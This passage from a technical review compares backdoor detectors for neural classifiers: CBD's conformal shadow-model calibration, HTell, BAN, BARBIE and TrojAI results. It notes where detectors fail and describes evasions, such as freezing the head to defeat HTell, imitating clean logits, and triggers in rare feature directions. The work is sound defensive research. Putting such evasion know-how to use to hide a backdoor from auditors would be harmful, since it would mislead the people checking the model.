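A defender who downloads a single model may have no other models to compare it with, but can compare the model's classes with each other. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a family of detectors that compute a statistic for each class and flag the model when one class is a clear outlier. The latent-noise score is only one number per model, so a defender who uses it has to know what scores clean models get. The most direct way to find out is to train clean models and score them.

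In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) used this idea to build the first backdoor detector with proven guarantees. Their detector adds Gaussian noise to input images rather than to latent features.

### Local dominant probability

The detector's score is the local dominant probability. To compute it, the defender takes one clean image from each class that the model classifies correctly. They make many noisy copies of each image (1,024 in the experiments) and record the share of copies that the model assigns to each class. They then average each class's share over the images and take the largest average.

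Suppose there are four classes, and a clean model assigns 94% of each image's noisy copies to the correct class and 2% to each of the others. Every class then has an average share of 25%, so the score is 0.25, the lowest possible value with four classes. Now suppose a backdoored model assigns to class 4, the target class, 30% of the noisy copies from each of classes 1, 2 and 3 and 97% of those from class 4. The average share of class 4 is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.97)/4, so the score is 0.47.

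A backdoor has this effect if its trigger is small and still works under noise. The target class then covers a neighbourhood of each triggered image. Since the triggered image is close to the original, adding noise to the original often produces an image in that neighbourhood. This happens to images from every class and always favours the target class, so the effect adds up in the average. Ordinary mistakes under noise are more likely to be spread across several classes.

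A model whose predictions scatter evenly over the classes under noise has a low local dominant probability, which is considered normal. If latent noise also scatters its predictions evenly, its latent-noise score is low too, which Pan and Tang consider suspicious.

### Ranking the suspect among shadow models

A local dominant probability also needs a reference point. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with ten classes, one group of 20 clean models averaged 0.445, although the minimum is 0.1. The defender therefore trains N clean models, called shadow models, with the same architecture as the suspect on a small clean dataset, and computes each one's score. If c of them score below the suspect, the suspect's p-value is

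q = 1 − (1 + c)/(N + 1).

The detector raises an alarm if q is at most a chosen level α, usually 0.05. This method, called conformal prediction, uses only ranks, so it makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

With 100 shadow models, the threshold is the 95th lowest shadow score. A suspect that scores above 95 of the shadow models has a p-value of 1 − 96/101, or 0.0495, and triggers an alarm, while one that scores above only 94 has a p-value of 0.059 and passes.

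Shadow models usually have much less training data than the suspect, and a few can score very high because they are poorly trained. These high scores raise the threshold and let backdoored models pass, so the defender can discard the m largest scores as outliers. The formula then uses N − m instead of N and counts at most N − m shadow models. Discarding 20 of 100 scores lowers the threshold to the 76th lowest of the original 100.

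### The bound on false positives

If a clean suspect's score comes from the same distribution as the scores of the 100 shadow models, the suspect is equally likely to have any of the 101 possible ranks. Its chance of scoring above at least 95 of the shadow models is 6/101, or 5.9%. Requiring 96 lowers this to 4.95%. With only ten shadow models, a clean suspect has a 9% chance of scoring above all of them, so no threshold taken from their scores can keep the average false-positive rate at 5%. At least 19 shadow models are needed, because a clean suspect has a 1/20 chance of scoring above all 19.

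The 5.9% is an average over all the sets of shadow models that a defender might train. A defender who trains one set and uses it for many suspects may be unlucky and get a threshold that is too low. Xiang and colleagues show that the false-positive rate is no worse than a random variable with the distribution

Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l), where l = ⌊α(N − m + 1)⌋.

With 100 shadow models and no discarded scores, the false-positive rate follows a Beta(6, 95) distribution across calibrations and is at most about 10% in 95% of them. Discarding 20 scores changes the distribution to Beta(25, 76), which raises the average rate to 25% and the 95% limit to about 32%.

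The bound still holds if a shadow model is at least as likely as a real clean model to exceed any given score. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is normal, because a model trained on little data has less accurate decision boundaries and makes more mistakes under noise. The score distributions on all four of their datasets fit this assumption. They also tested whether unbalanced training data raises a clean model's score. Adding 4,400 images to one class made no significant difference: the average score was 0.429, compared with 0.445 for balanced data.

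A defender with only one unfamiliar model cannot make the same check, because it requires fully trained clean models. Xiang and colleagues point out that anyone who had such models could use one of them instead of the suspect model.

### The detection guarantee

The other guarantee concerns backdoors that the detector cannot miss. Let s be the threshold from the shadow models, and let Δ be the largest distance by which the trigger moves any of the sampled images. Let π be the trigger's robustness, meaning the share of noisy copies of a triggered image that the model assigns to the target class, for whichever sampled image has the lowest share. The detector always raises an alarm if

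Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)).

The proof uses the same argument as Cohen's certificate, but starts from the triggered image. The model assigns at least a share π of the noisy copies of that image to the target class. The clean image is at most Δ away, so the model assigns at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ) of its noisy copies to the target class. This lower bound holds for every sampled image, and therefore for the average. If the bound is above s, the score is too.

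With σ = 0.25, s = 0.3 and π = 0.95, the limit is 0.25 × (0.52 + 1.64), or 0.54. On a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, a trigger of that size could change every colour value by about 2.5 steps out of 255. If the trigger survives noise only 60% of the time (π = 0.6), the limit falls to 0.19. Stronger noise raises the limit directly, but it can also raise s and lower π.

The guarantee holds however the backdoor was planted, even if the attacker fully controlled training. It also holds if the shadow models are unrepresentative, because the proof works for any threshold s, and only the false-positive bound depends on how representative they are.

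A defender can't check the condition for a particular suspect model because they don't know the trigger. But if the model passes the test, then, apart from sampling error, it has no trigger that meets the condition on the sampled images. An alarm doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, because a clean model would also raise one if some small pattern happened to push every image robustly into one class.

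The condition on the trigger makes a guarantee possible. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) concludes that, under very general assumptions, no detector can work without assuming something about the attacker or the data.

### Detection rates on four datasets

Xiang and colleagues first tested the detector on faint random patterns with a length of at most 0.75. For each dataset, they trained 50 clean models and 50 backdoored ones, all of the latter with an attack success rate of at least 90%. In the table, "certified" means the attack met the condition of the guarantee.

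| Dataset | Detected | Certified | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

The detector caught every certified attack, as the theorem requires. The reported results are the best over a range of noise levels and numbers of discarded scores, so a defender choosing these settings in advance might do worse. For patterns with lengths between 0.75 and 1.5, the best detection rates were 100% on the first three datasets and 84% on TinyImageNet. Certification fell to 68% on traffic signs and 28% on TinyImageNet.

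A second experiment used more common triggers and a noise level chosen from the shadow models alone. It left out TinyImageNet because training on it required too much computation. The next table shows detection rates, with certified rates in brackets, when the defender discards a fifth of the shadow scores.

| Dataset | σ | Small patch | Faint chessboard | Blended pattern | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
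| GTSRB | 1.15 | 90% (15%) | 95% (85%) | 95% (35%) | 0% |
| SVHN | 0.39 | 95% (65%) | 100% (100%) | 90% (80%) | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 75% (25%) | 100% (100%) | 60% (40%) | 25% |

When no scores were discarded, the average detection rate fell from 88.9% to 77.2%, but there were no false positives on any of the three datasets. The 25% false positive rate on CIFAR-10 with discarded scores matches the average the Beta bound allows, so the bound was realistic there about the risk of discarding scores. Neural Cleanse detected 67.8% of the same backdoored models and flagged between 20% and 40% of the clean ones.

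Xiang and colleagues increased σ until the shadow models classified fewer than 10% of noisy copies correctly on average, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. With noise this strong, the score probably depends less on each image's surroundings than on the class to which the model assigns almost any heavily noisy image, much like the "sink" in the titration experiments.

Patches have low certified rates because they change a few pixels by a large amount, which makes Δ large. The detector also fails on WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly, because WaNet's triggers stop working when noise is added. Xiang and colleagues argue that a simple defence can therefore remove these triggers. When they classified traffic signs and house numbers by a vote over noisy copies, WaNet's success rate dropped quickly with little loss of accuracy. They did not consider backdoors with several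 triggers or target classes.

On one graphics card, training and scoring 100 shadow models for traffic signs takes about 1.3 hours, while 50 models for TinyImageNet take about 35 hours. The defender can reuse the shadow models to test other suspect models for the same task. With only ten shadow models, detection rates changed little in most cases, but the false-positive guarantee is much weaker.

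### When the reference models do not match

Later work has applied similar calibration to other problems, with mixed results for false positives. The closest successor, *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tests for poisoned training images instead of backdoored models. It adds Gaussian noise to copies of an image, finds the largest change in any class's probability for each noisy copy, and averages these changes. A small average suggests a trigger. *RPP* sets its threshold from clean images, and its guarantee covers triggers above a certain size, while *CBD*'s covers those below a certain size.

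Lin and colleagues bound the false-positive rate at α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration images. With α = 0.05 and n = 100, the bound is about 6%. The measured rates ranged from 1.2% to 23.9% on SVHN and from 5.9% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10, depending on how unbalanced the classes were. They train their model on the images they want to screen. If the model has not seen the calibration images, its predictions for them may be less stable, which would raise the threshold and cause false alarms.

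Conformal methods require that a test item and the reference items be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) uses conformal p-values to find poisoned image-text pairs. It states this assumption explicitly and describes it as a reasonable approximation when the reference set contains almost no poisoned pairs. When the items are whole models, keeping backdoored models out of the reference set is not enough to ensure exchangeability, because clean models can differ in how their developers trained them.

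*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports such a case with language models. Its detector analyses how fine-tuning changed a model's weights, without adding noise, and uses the highest score among clean models as its threshold. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate exceeded the threshold by 5% and 6%. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. But this correction only works for differences the defender has anticipated.

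Another problem with a small reference set is that a new clean model may score higher than every model in it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests adapters, small sets of weights that modify a language model. All 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than all four clean ones, but according to the paper, the resulting threshold describes only those four. By the same ranking argument as before, a fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than the other four on any one score.

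### Thresholds from known clean and poisoned models

A defender who also trains poisoned models can set the threshold by weighing missed backdoors against false alarms. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for a consumer-protection authority that secretly tests a company selling model training. The authority supplies the data and specifies the training method, then checks whether the model it receives has a backdoor. The triggers are natural images from outside the task, such as the fruit and vegetables that one poisoned model classified as horses.

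The authority trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. To compare two models, it runs both on the same images, measures the cosine distance between their logits for each image, and takes the standard deviation of these distances. A suspect's score is the median of these standard deviations across the clean models. The authority picks the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is the share of poisoned models detected plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. J is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

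Berta and colleagues tested each of the 28 models against the rest. With ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, J was 0.86, which means 26 of the 28 verdicts were correct. J rose to 1 when the models had been trained to resist adversarial examples. With 28 models, even a perfect result has a 95% lower limit of 0.80 for J.

Comparing the models on random images worked less well. On a set of ten ImageNet classes, J fell from 0.86 with test images to 0.50 with random ones. On a face-recognition task, it fell to −0.43, which is worse than guessing. These results come from a different measurement than the latent-noise score, but they are another reason to prefer real images to random tensors as anchors.

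A dishonest company could train its poisoned model to imitate a clean model's logits. In a test that included such models, J was only 0.48 with test images, even with 180 reference models. It reached 0.72 with images generated to resemble possible backdoor inputs.

The authority's main advantage over Xiang and colleagues' setting is that it knows the training data and method, so its clean models should differ from an honest company's model only through random variation. Someone who downloads a finished model often doesn't know how it was trained, and so can't build such a close match. Calibrating this way takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, and it can raise a false alarm when a company has merely trained for fewer rounds than agreed.

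Yu and colleagues also used known models, 160 clean and 864 backdoored, to set a separate threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset. Their detector, which examines only the final layer's weights, found 97% of backdoored models and flagged 4.2% of clean ones in their full benchmark. They found that the fixed thresholds of three earlier detectors were no longer the best choice when the architecture or dataset changed. Another detector, BARBIE, flagged 59% of clean models. They think this may be because those models came from different random seeds.

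### Applying the method to latent noise

Nobody has published a calibration of this kind for the latent-noise score, but the ranking works with any score. To look for low values, the defender would count how many shadow models score above the suspect. To look for both low and high values, they could flag the suspect if its score falls in the lowest 2.5% or the highest 2.5%.

The assumption about shadow models is harder to satisfy. Too little training shifts the local dominant probability in a safe direction by raising the threshold, but its effect on the latent-noise score is less predictable. A shadow model trained on little data may be less confident on the anchor, which lowers the score, but it may also have shorter weight rows in the head, which raises the score. In a two-sided test, a mismatch in either direction can cause false alarms.

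The detection guarantee could in principle also apply to latent noise. Xiang and colleagues do not discuss this case, so this is an inference from their theorem. Their proof requires only Gaussian noise and a function that assigns a class to each noisy point, and the head is such a function. The theorem therefore holds for the head if Δ is how far the trigger moves the latent features and the defender counts labels instead of averaging KL divergences.

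With the image test's σ of 0.5, s = 0.3 and π = 0.95, the limit on this distance is 1.08. But if the head is linear, the trigger has to move the features by at least 0.82, or they would be too close to the boundary for 95% of noisy copies to stay in the target class. The guarantee then covers only distances between 0.82 and 1.08. Changing π shifts this range but keeps its width at 0.26. The guarantee therefore applies only if every sampled image from outside the target class already has features within 0.26 of that class's boundary.

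Many triggers move features much further. In several networks that Yu and colleagues examined, triggered images formed a cluster separate from clean images in feature space. The theorem's condition would not hold for backdoors like these, so it would guarantee nothing about them. Yu and colleagues also describe triggers that hardly move the features at all. The theorem would cover those only if clean images from every other class were also very close to the target class's boundary.

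If the condition holds, the result also sets an upper limit on the latent-noise score. Suppose the model gives its leading class a probability of 0.99 on the anchor. Each draw that changes the label produces a KL divergence of at least 0.64, because the probability of that class must fall to one half or less. If 30% of draws change the label, the average divergence is at least 0.19, and the score at κ = 5 is at most 0.39.

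The text test is closer to the theorem's setting because the trigger and the noise both enter at the embedding layer. On the earlier estimate, Pan and Tang's trigger has a length of about 0.55. With σ = 0.12 and the same s and π, the limit is 0.26, so the guarantee would not cover the trigger. Covering it would require a σ slightly above 0.25, provided the stronger noise did not also raise the clean models' scores or make the trigger less reliable.

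## Random noise compared with other ways of probing latent features

The latent-noise score measures how far noise moves a model's predictions, but not which class they move to. Suppose two models with five classes both give class A a probability of 0.99 on the anchor and divide the rest evenly. In both, 2% of noise draws change the prediction, each time giving some other class 0.99. The changed predictions are spread evenly over the other four classes in the first model, but all go to class D in the second. Every change produces the same KL divergence, so both models score 0.55 at κ = 5. In several other tests that work inside the network, however, a shift towards one class is the clearest sign of a backdoor.

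### Random vectors fed directly to the head

HTell, the detector in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, replaces the latent features with random vectors, or probes. The defender runs only the head on these probes and averages each class's probability over all of them. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor targeting that class.

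HTell compares the classes with each other instead of measuring a change from an undisturbed prediction, so it needs no anchor input. This relies on the assumption that a clean head is not strongly biased towards any class.

The probes still have to resemble features that the head could receive. The defender finds the range of those features by running 32 images of random pixels through the feature extractor. If the features are never negative, as after a ReLU, each coordinate of a probe is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. If the features can have either sign, as in many networks that normalize them, the probes are Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of at least a third of the largest absolute feature value. For example, if that value is 6, the standard deviation must be at least 2.

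Choosing the wrong probe distribution makes HTell much less accurate. On ResNet18, it detected 99.1% of backdoored models and flagged 1.1% of clean ones with uniform probes, but detected 81.3% and flagged 8.2% with Gaussian probes. On PreactResNet18, whose features can be negative, it detected 57.1% of backdoored models with uniform probes and 98.1% with Gaussian probes.

The paper does not derive this difference, but the formula for a linear head explains part of it. Suppose a backdoor raises each of the target class's 512 weights by 0.02. On uniform probes, the target's logit rises by 5.1 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.13, so nearly every probe shows the effect. On Gaussian probes with σ = 1, the average rise is zero and the standard deviation is 0.45. Without bias terms, the target's average probability on Gaussian probes can't exceed one half. The backdoor could still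 be detectable, since a clean head with ten classes should give each class about 10%.

This backdoor would be hard to detect from the latent-noise score. In a two-class model where the weight difference w has length 1 and the change is perpendicular to w, the squared length of w rises from 1 to 1.2. If the anchor's probabilities stay the same, the average divergence for small noise rises by 20%, well within the 35% sampling error of 16 draws.

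For PreactResNet18, HTell uses a different statistic, the square root of the sum of a class's squared probabilities across probes. A class with a probability of 0.1 on each of 100 probes scores 1, while a class with a probability of 1 on ten probes and 0 on the rest scores about 3.2, although both average 0.1. This statistic helps when only some directions activate the backdoor.

HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored image classifiers, identifying the correct target class, and wrongly flagged nine of 426 clean ones. It took 13 milliseconds per model on a graphics card and 83 on a Raspberry Pi. Running it requires no task images or gradients. However, choosing the probes, statistic and threshold for each architecture required 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and a defender needs data to train those.

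Ranking models by HTell is useful even without a threshold. In collections of 100 clean and ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the ranking's average precision was at least 91% for each of four architectures, compared with about 9% for a random order. This setting is closer to that of a node that compares its neighbours without knowing which are clean.

Some backdoors have no single target class. An all-to-all attack, for example, makes the classifier label triggered images from each class as the next class. A variant of HTell tests for these backdoors by comparing the averages for all classes with those of clean reference models. It found 693 of 700 such backdoors and wrongly flagged eight of 210 clean models.

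An attacker who knows about HTell can easily evade it by training a clean model, freezing its head, and retraining the other layers on poisoned data. This attack reduced detection to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs, while clean accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. Inserting the probes one block earlier restored detection to 92.1% and 89.3%. A frozen head would also limit a test that adds latent noise just before the head, because only the model's features on the anchor could reveal the backdoor.

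### Worst-case noise

Random noise seldom points in the direction that would change the classifier's output most. For example, a two-class linear head might have 512 features, a weight difference of length 1 and a logit gap of 2. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 2.26, but the resulting change in the gap has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so reversing the prediction would take a draw 20 standard deviations from the mean. A vector of the same length pointed straight at the boundary reduces the gap by 2.26, which reverses the prediction. In a deeper network, the defender can search for such a direction by following the gradient of the loss in small steps.

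Finding one doesn't show that a model has a backdoor, because clean models also fail under carefully chosen noise. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, therefore looked at where the errors go. Their detector works as follows:

1. Multiply each neuron's incoming weights by one factor and its bias by another. On CIFAR-10, the factors can differ from 1 by up to 30%. A search of 30 steps finds the factors that most increase the loss on clean images.
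2. Learn a mask that separates the latent features the undisturbed model needs for correct answers from the rest.
3. Run clean images through the disturbed network, pass mainly the remaining features to the last layer, and count the predictions for each class.

If one class receives a large share of the images, the detector reports a backdoor. In a test, a small four-layer network assigned 3,607 of 5,000 images to the target class when it had a backdoor, compared with 419 when it was clean. An even split among the ten classes would put 500 in each.

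Because the search scales weights and biases by separate factors, it can activate neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, like the backdoor neurons Gu and colleagues found. If a neuron's weighted inputs add up to 3 and its bias is −3.5, the total is −0.5 and a ReLU outputs zero. Raising the weights by 20% and shrinking the bias by 20% gives 3.6 − 2.8, or 0.8, and the neuron becomes active. Random noise could also activate such neurons, but it would not favor backdoor neurons over others.

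Xu and colleagues compared clean and backdoored models under worst-case noise of increasing strength. The backdoored network assigned more and more images from every class to the target class, while the clean network made fewer errors and showed no such concentration. They did not compare worst-case noise with random noise of the same size, so the experiment does not show how much the search for worst-case noise contributes. The search starts from a random point and its results varied between runs, so they added the mask.

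On CIFAR-10, with three architectures and five attacks, the detector found 290 of 300 backdoored models and flagged none of 60 clean ones. In five of the ten models it missed, the trigger was a faint pattern blended over the whole image. It found 59 of the 60 models backdoored with WaNet, whose triggers stop working under pixel noise. The test uses images without triggers, so the noise added inside the network does not have to leave a trigger intact.

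The defender needs full access to the parameters and a set of clean images about 1% the size of the training set, or 500 images for CIFAR-10. A test took 56 seconds for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and about 19 minutes for one trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The mask is sensitive to its settings. In one example, raising the penalty on its size from 0.7 to 0.8 reduced the sum of its 8,192 entries from 7,898 to 597. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed mask doesn't always separate clean features from backdoor features.

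### Competition between latent representations

Zhang, Bai and colleagues wanted a test that would withstand attackers who adapt to it. Earlier detectors measured the distance between clean and triggered inputs in feature space, which an attacker can reduce during training. But a triggered input must still override the image's original class, so *BARBIE* measures how strongly one latent vector dominates another.

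The relative competition score is computed by splitting the network at a middle layer and mixing two latent vectors from that layer, one for class b and one for class k. The score is the smallest share β of the class k vector at which the rest of the network predicts k. If the layers after the split were linear, and the class b vector gave b a logit 6 higher than k's while the class k vector gave k a logit 4 higher than b's, the prediction would change at β = 0.6.

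In a trial with real images, a backdoor could raise or lower this score. The target class's average was unusually high (0.65) when one patch worked on every image, and unusually low (0.17) when each image had its own trigger, which has little effect on other images. A one-sided test would miss one of these attacks, which is another reason to treat both high and low latent-noise scores as suspicious.

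The full method needs no images. For each class, gradient descent constructs one latent vector that makes the model as confident as possible in that class, and another that also pushes the output away from all other classes. The second vector is meant to bring out any backdoor features. With 43 classes, this gives 1,806 competition scores, and the detector also calculates averages and measures of their distribution. It compares all of these values with the ranges found in clean reference models, after widening those ranges to reduce false alarms.

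Zhang and colleagues used about 60 clean reference models for each of their four main datasets. They detected at least 91% of backdoors that work on images from any class, and flagged 0.3% to 3.7% of clean models. Detection fell to 84% in the worst case when the trigger worked on only one class. It also fell when the reference models came from another task, averaging 79% with Fashion-MNIST models as references for CIFAR-10.

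BARBIE detected over 99.6% of the backdoored models in tests of each of two adaptive attacks. One attack trained models to give triggered images nearly the same features as clean images of the target class, and the other scattered the triggered images' features widely. However, neither attack was designed to make the competition scores look normal, so the results show that BARBIE resists attacks on feature distances, but not that it would resist an attacker who trains against it directly.

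When other researchers ran BARBIE on the HTell benchmark, it detected 88% of backdoored models. Its false-positive rate was higher than originally reported, ranging from 15% on handwritten digits to 68% on TinyImageNet.

Differences in random seeds may not be the only cause, because the researchers had few reference models. They calibrated on 150 clean models across 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, or seven or eight for each. By the ranking argument used for shadow models, a new clean model has a 25% chance of falling outside the range of seven others on any one measure, compared with 3% for a range set by 60. BARBIE checks hundreds of measures on some datasets, and Zhang and colleagues found that false alarms fell sharply as they added references. But the small number of references can't be the whole explanation, because BARBIE flagged only three of 20 in a smaller test with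 ten clean models for calibration.

BARBIE is also slow when there are many classes, because it repeats its optimization for each one. In the same comparison, it took about three minutes per CIFAR-10 model and over five hours per TinyImageNet model.

### Differences between the four tests

| Test | What changes | Random or optimized | Clean data needed | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
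| Latent-noise score | Features of one anchor input | Random | None, or one image as the anchor | Average movement of the prediction |
| HTell | Random vectors replace the features | Random | None to run, but calibration needs models of known status | Highest average probability of any class |
| BAN | Weights and biases of neurons, with a mask on the features | Optimized | About 1% of the training set | Share of clean images that move to one class |
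| BARBIE | Mixtures of two constructed latent vectors | Optimized | None to run, but calibration needs clean models | How much of one vector it takes to override another |

The latent-noise score is the only one of the four that does not use the identity of the classes. A node already computes every disturbed prediction, so it could correct this with almost no extra computation by averaging the probabilities by class as well as the divergences. In the example with two five-class models, the class averages would distinguish the model whose changed predictions all go to class D.

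Averages from a single anchor image would be hard to interpret, because most of the errors can fall in a neighbouring class that is not the backdoor's target. BAN reduces this problem by using many images from all classes. HTell avoids it by using no images, but its probes may then miss a backdoor triggered only by a narrow set of features.

### Detectors on unseen models in TrojAI

Developers usually evaluate a detector on models they trained themselves. TrojAI, the US programme on backdoor detection, used a stricter test. Teams developed their detectors on models they were given, then submitted the software to the US standards agency NIST, which ran it on hidden test models. Since teams could submit about twice a day and adjust to the results, NIST kept a second hidden set to check for overfitting.

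In the final report, Reese and colleagues describe overfitting as a constant problem. Most detectors worked well across changes in architecture and source dataset, but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the number of training epochs and the characteristics of the trigger. This sensitivity is a reason for caution about HTell's 99% result, because most of its calibration and test models shared the same default training settings.

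Weight analysis had uneven results across tasks. One team's method, which feeds simple statistics of the weights to a classifier, reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 on a reinforcement-learning task and 0.95 on a language task, but only 0.75 on object detection. On malware detectors it scored 0.99 in two rounds and 0.72 in a third. Trigger inversion held up better as models grew. Combining detectors improved results on the test models, more so when the detectors came from different teams, but the gains did not carry over consistently to the second hidden set.

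A further check used models whose backdoors worked less reliably than those in the official tests. On question-answering models, most detectors did almost as well as before, with a median drop in the area under the curve of less than 0.05. On large language models, the results were much worse. Four detectors had perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones in the official tests, but on a set with 12 less reliable backdoors, the weakest of the four did little better than guessing.

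Reese and colleagues list weight analysis and trigger inversion among the successful methods, but no family of detectors based on noise. Erichson and colleagues had published their titration test in 2020, and two of them, Erichson and Mahoney, were on the team that developed the weight statistics. The teams may have preferred weight analysis for its speed, so the omission doesn't show that noise tests failed. But the latent-noise score lacks the kind of evidence that TrojAI produced for weight analysis and trigger inversion.

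## Backdoors the score misses and clean models it flags

### Backdoors in rare directions

Isotropic noise moves the latent features far overall, but only a short distance along any one direction. Pan and Tang don't state how many latent features their image network has. If it has 512, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √512, or about 11, but its component along any given direction has a standard deviation of only 0.5. A trigger that shifts the features by 3 along one direction moves them a much shorter distance than the noise does, but the noise almost never reproduces that shift.

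The table shows how quickly the chance falls as the required shift grows. It assumes that the model gives one class a probability of 0.99 on the anchor, and that the target class's probability jumps to 0.99 once a shift in the right direction reaches the stated size. The scores use κ = 5.

| Shift needed | Draws that reach it | Audits of 16 draws with at least one hit | Score if the average were exact |
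|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 31% | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.13% | 2.1% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.05% | 0.999 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 63 million | 1.000 |

Even when a shift of 1 is enough to trigger the backdoor, 69% of audits never trigger it and give the model a perfect score. If the backdoor needs a shift of 1 along two perpendicular directions at once, only 0.05% of noise draws trigger it.

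More draws do not solve the problem, because the score is an average. Several billion draws would probably include one that reaches a shift of 3, but a single divergence of 4.5 among a billion draws raises the average by only 0.0000000045. The defender would have to examine individual draws, for example by listing every class that any draw produced. That list also grows for clean models, since enough draws eventually reach ordinary classes.

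Larger noise is more likely to produce the shift that triggers a backdoor, but it also disturbs clean models more. At σ = 1.5, a shift of 3 is two standard deviations away, so 2.3% of draws reach it. For small noise, however, the average divergence grows with σ², so tripling σ multiplies it by about nine. If two clean models have average divergences of 0.01 and 0.02 at σ = 0.5, they score 0.95 and 0.90 at that noise level, but about 0.64 and 0.41 at σ = 1.5. A backdoored model that otherwise matches the first clean model scores about 0.38 at σ = 1.5, close to the second clean model's 0.41.

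The right noise level depends on how far the trigger moves the features, which the defender doesn't know. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found the same difficulty with adding noise to inputs to neutralize backdoors. The method requires a bound on how much a triggered input can differ from the original. Without one, the defender may need so much noise that the classifier becomes useless on clean inputs. A detector is less restricted because nobody has to rely on the classifier's predictions under noise, so the defender can test several noise levels and compare the resulting curves between models.

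Choosing the directions is more efficient than adding more noise in all of them. With a linear head, the defender needs no noise at all. The distance from the anchor's features to the boundary between its leading class a and another class k is

(h_a − h_k) / ‖v_a − v_k‖,

so with 43 classes, 42 divisions give every distance exactly. A boundary at a distance of 3, which random noise would almost never reach, is as easy to find as one at a distance of 0.3. The defender can then check whether one class is unusually close, as Iwahana and colleagues found for the target class in all 18 of their backdoored networks.

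If nonlinear layers follow the noise, the defender can restrict it to directions that matter for real data, such as the differences between the average features of each class. With 43 classes, there are at most 42 such independent directions. Noise with the same total length of 11 then has a standard deviation of 1.75 in each direction instead of 0.5, so 4.3% of draws reach a shift of 3 along a given direction, and 16 draws have an even chance of including at least one such shift. But this noise never moves the features along a direction outside this set. A search for worst-case noise can find any direction, but it also finds directions that make clean models fail.

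### The scale of the features

The score also depends on the units in which a network happens to express its features. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive constant c multiplies its output by c. If someone multiplies the weights and biases that produce z by c, and divides the head's weights V by c, the two changes cancel and every prediction stays the same:

(V/c)(cz) + b = Vz + b.

They do not cancel for the noise, because the defender adds it after the multiplication:

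(V/c)(cz + ε) + b = Vz + Vε/c + b.

Testing the rescaled model at noise level σ is the same as testing the original at σ/c. Suppose a two-class model is undecided about the anchor and has a weight difference of length 1. At σ = 0.5 and κ = 5, it scores 0.86. Rescaling it with c = 2 raises the score to 0.96, and c = 0.5 lowers it to 0.57, although all three versions classify every input identically. A score can therefore be low merely because the features are small, or high merely because they are large.

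The same objection arose in a debate about flat minima. A minimum is flat if the training loss hardly changes when the network's parameters change slightly, and many researchers expect networks at flat minima to do better on new data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) multiplied one layer of a ReLU network by a constant and divided the next by the same constant. The network still computed the same function, but common measures of its flatness changed. They proved that nearly any minimum of a network with one hidden layer has an equivalent network whose loss surface is arbitrarily sharply curved. They also showed that another measure, the volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays low, is infinite for every minimum and so cannot tell them apart.

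Dinh and colleagues traced the problem to a mismatch between a fixed distance in parameter space, which depends on how a network is parameterized, and the KL divergence between two predictions, which does not. The latent-noise score has a similar mismatch because it compares predictions with a KL divergence but sets the size of the noise in the units of the features.

According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), the objection cast doubt on simple measures of curvature, but the overall evidence still favours flat minima. The paper also found both sharp and flat models that generalized perfectly on synthetic tasks. By analogy, comparing models' latent-noise scores at a fixed σ is unreliable unless their features have similar scales.

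The remedy is to set σ relative to the size of the features. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) does this in its theory of why flat minima generalize, adding noise to a network's features with a width proportional to the length of each example's feature vector. It derives a measure of flatness that takes the size of the weights into account. Rescaling a layer does not change this measure, and on CIFAR-10 it predicted generalization better than the other flatness measures tested. A defender could similarly choose noise whose length is, say, a quarter of the typical length of z on real inputs. Multiplying the features by c would then multiply the noise by c too, so the score would stay the same.

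A single σ for all features is still not enough, because each ReLU neuron can have its own scaling constant. Suppose two features each have a typical size of 1 and a weight of 1 in the gap between two logits. With σ at half the typical size, the noise in the gap has a variance of 0.5. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves the model's predictions unchanged. But if the defender sets σ at half the root-mean-square size of the two features, σ rises to 3.55 and the variance to 12.8. Giving each feature its own noise level, 5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, restores the variance to 0.5.

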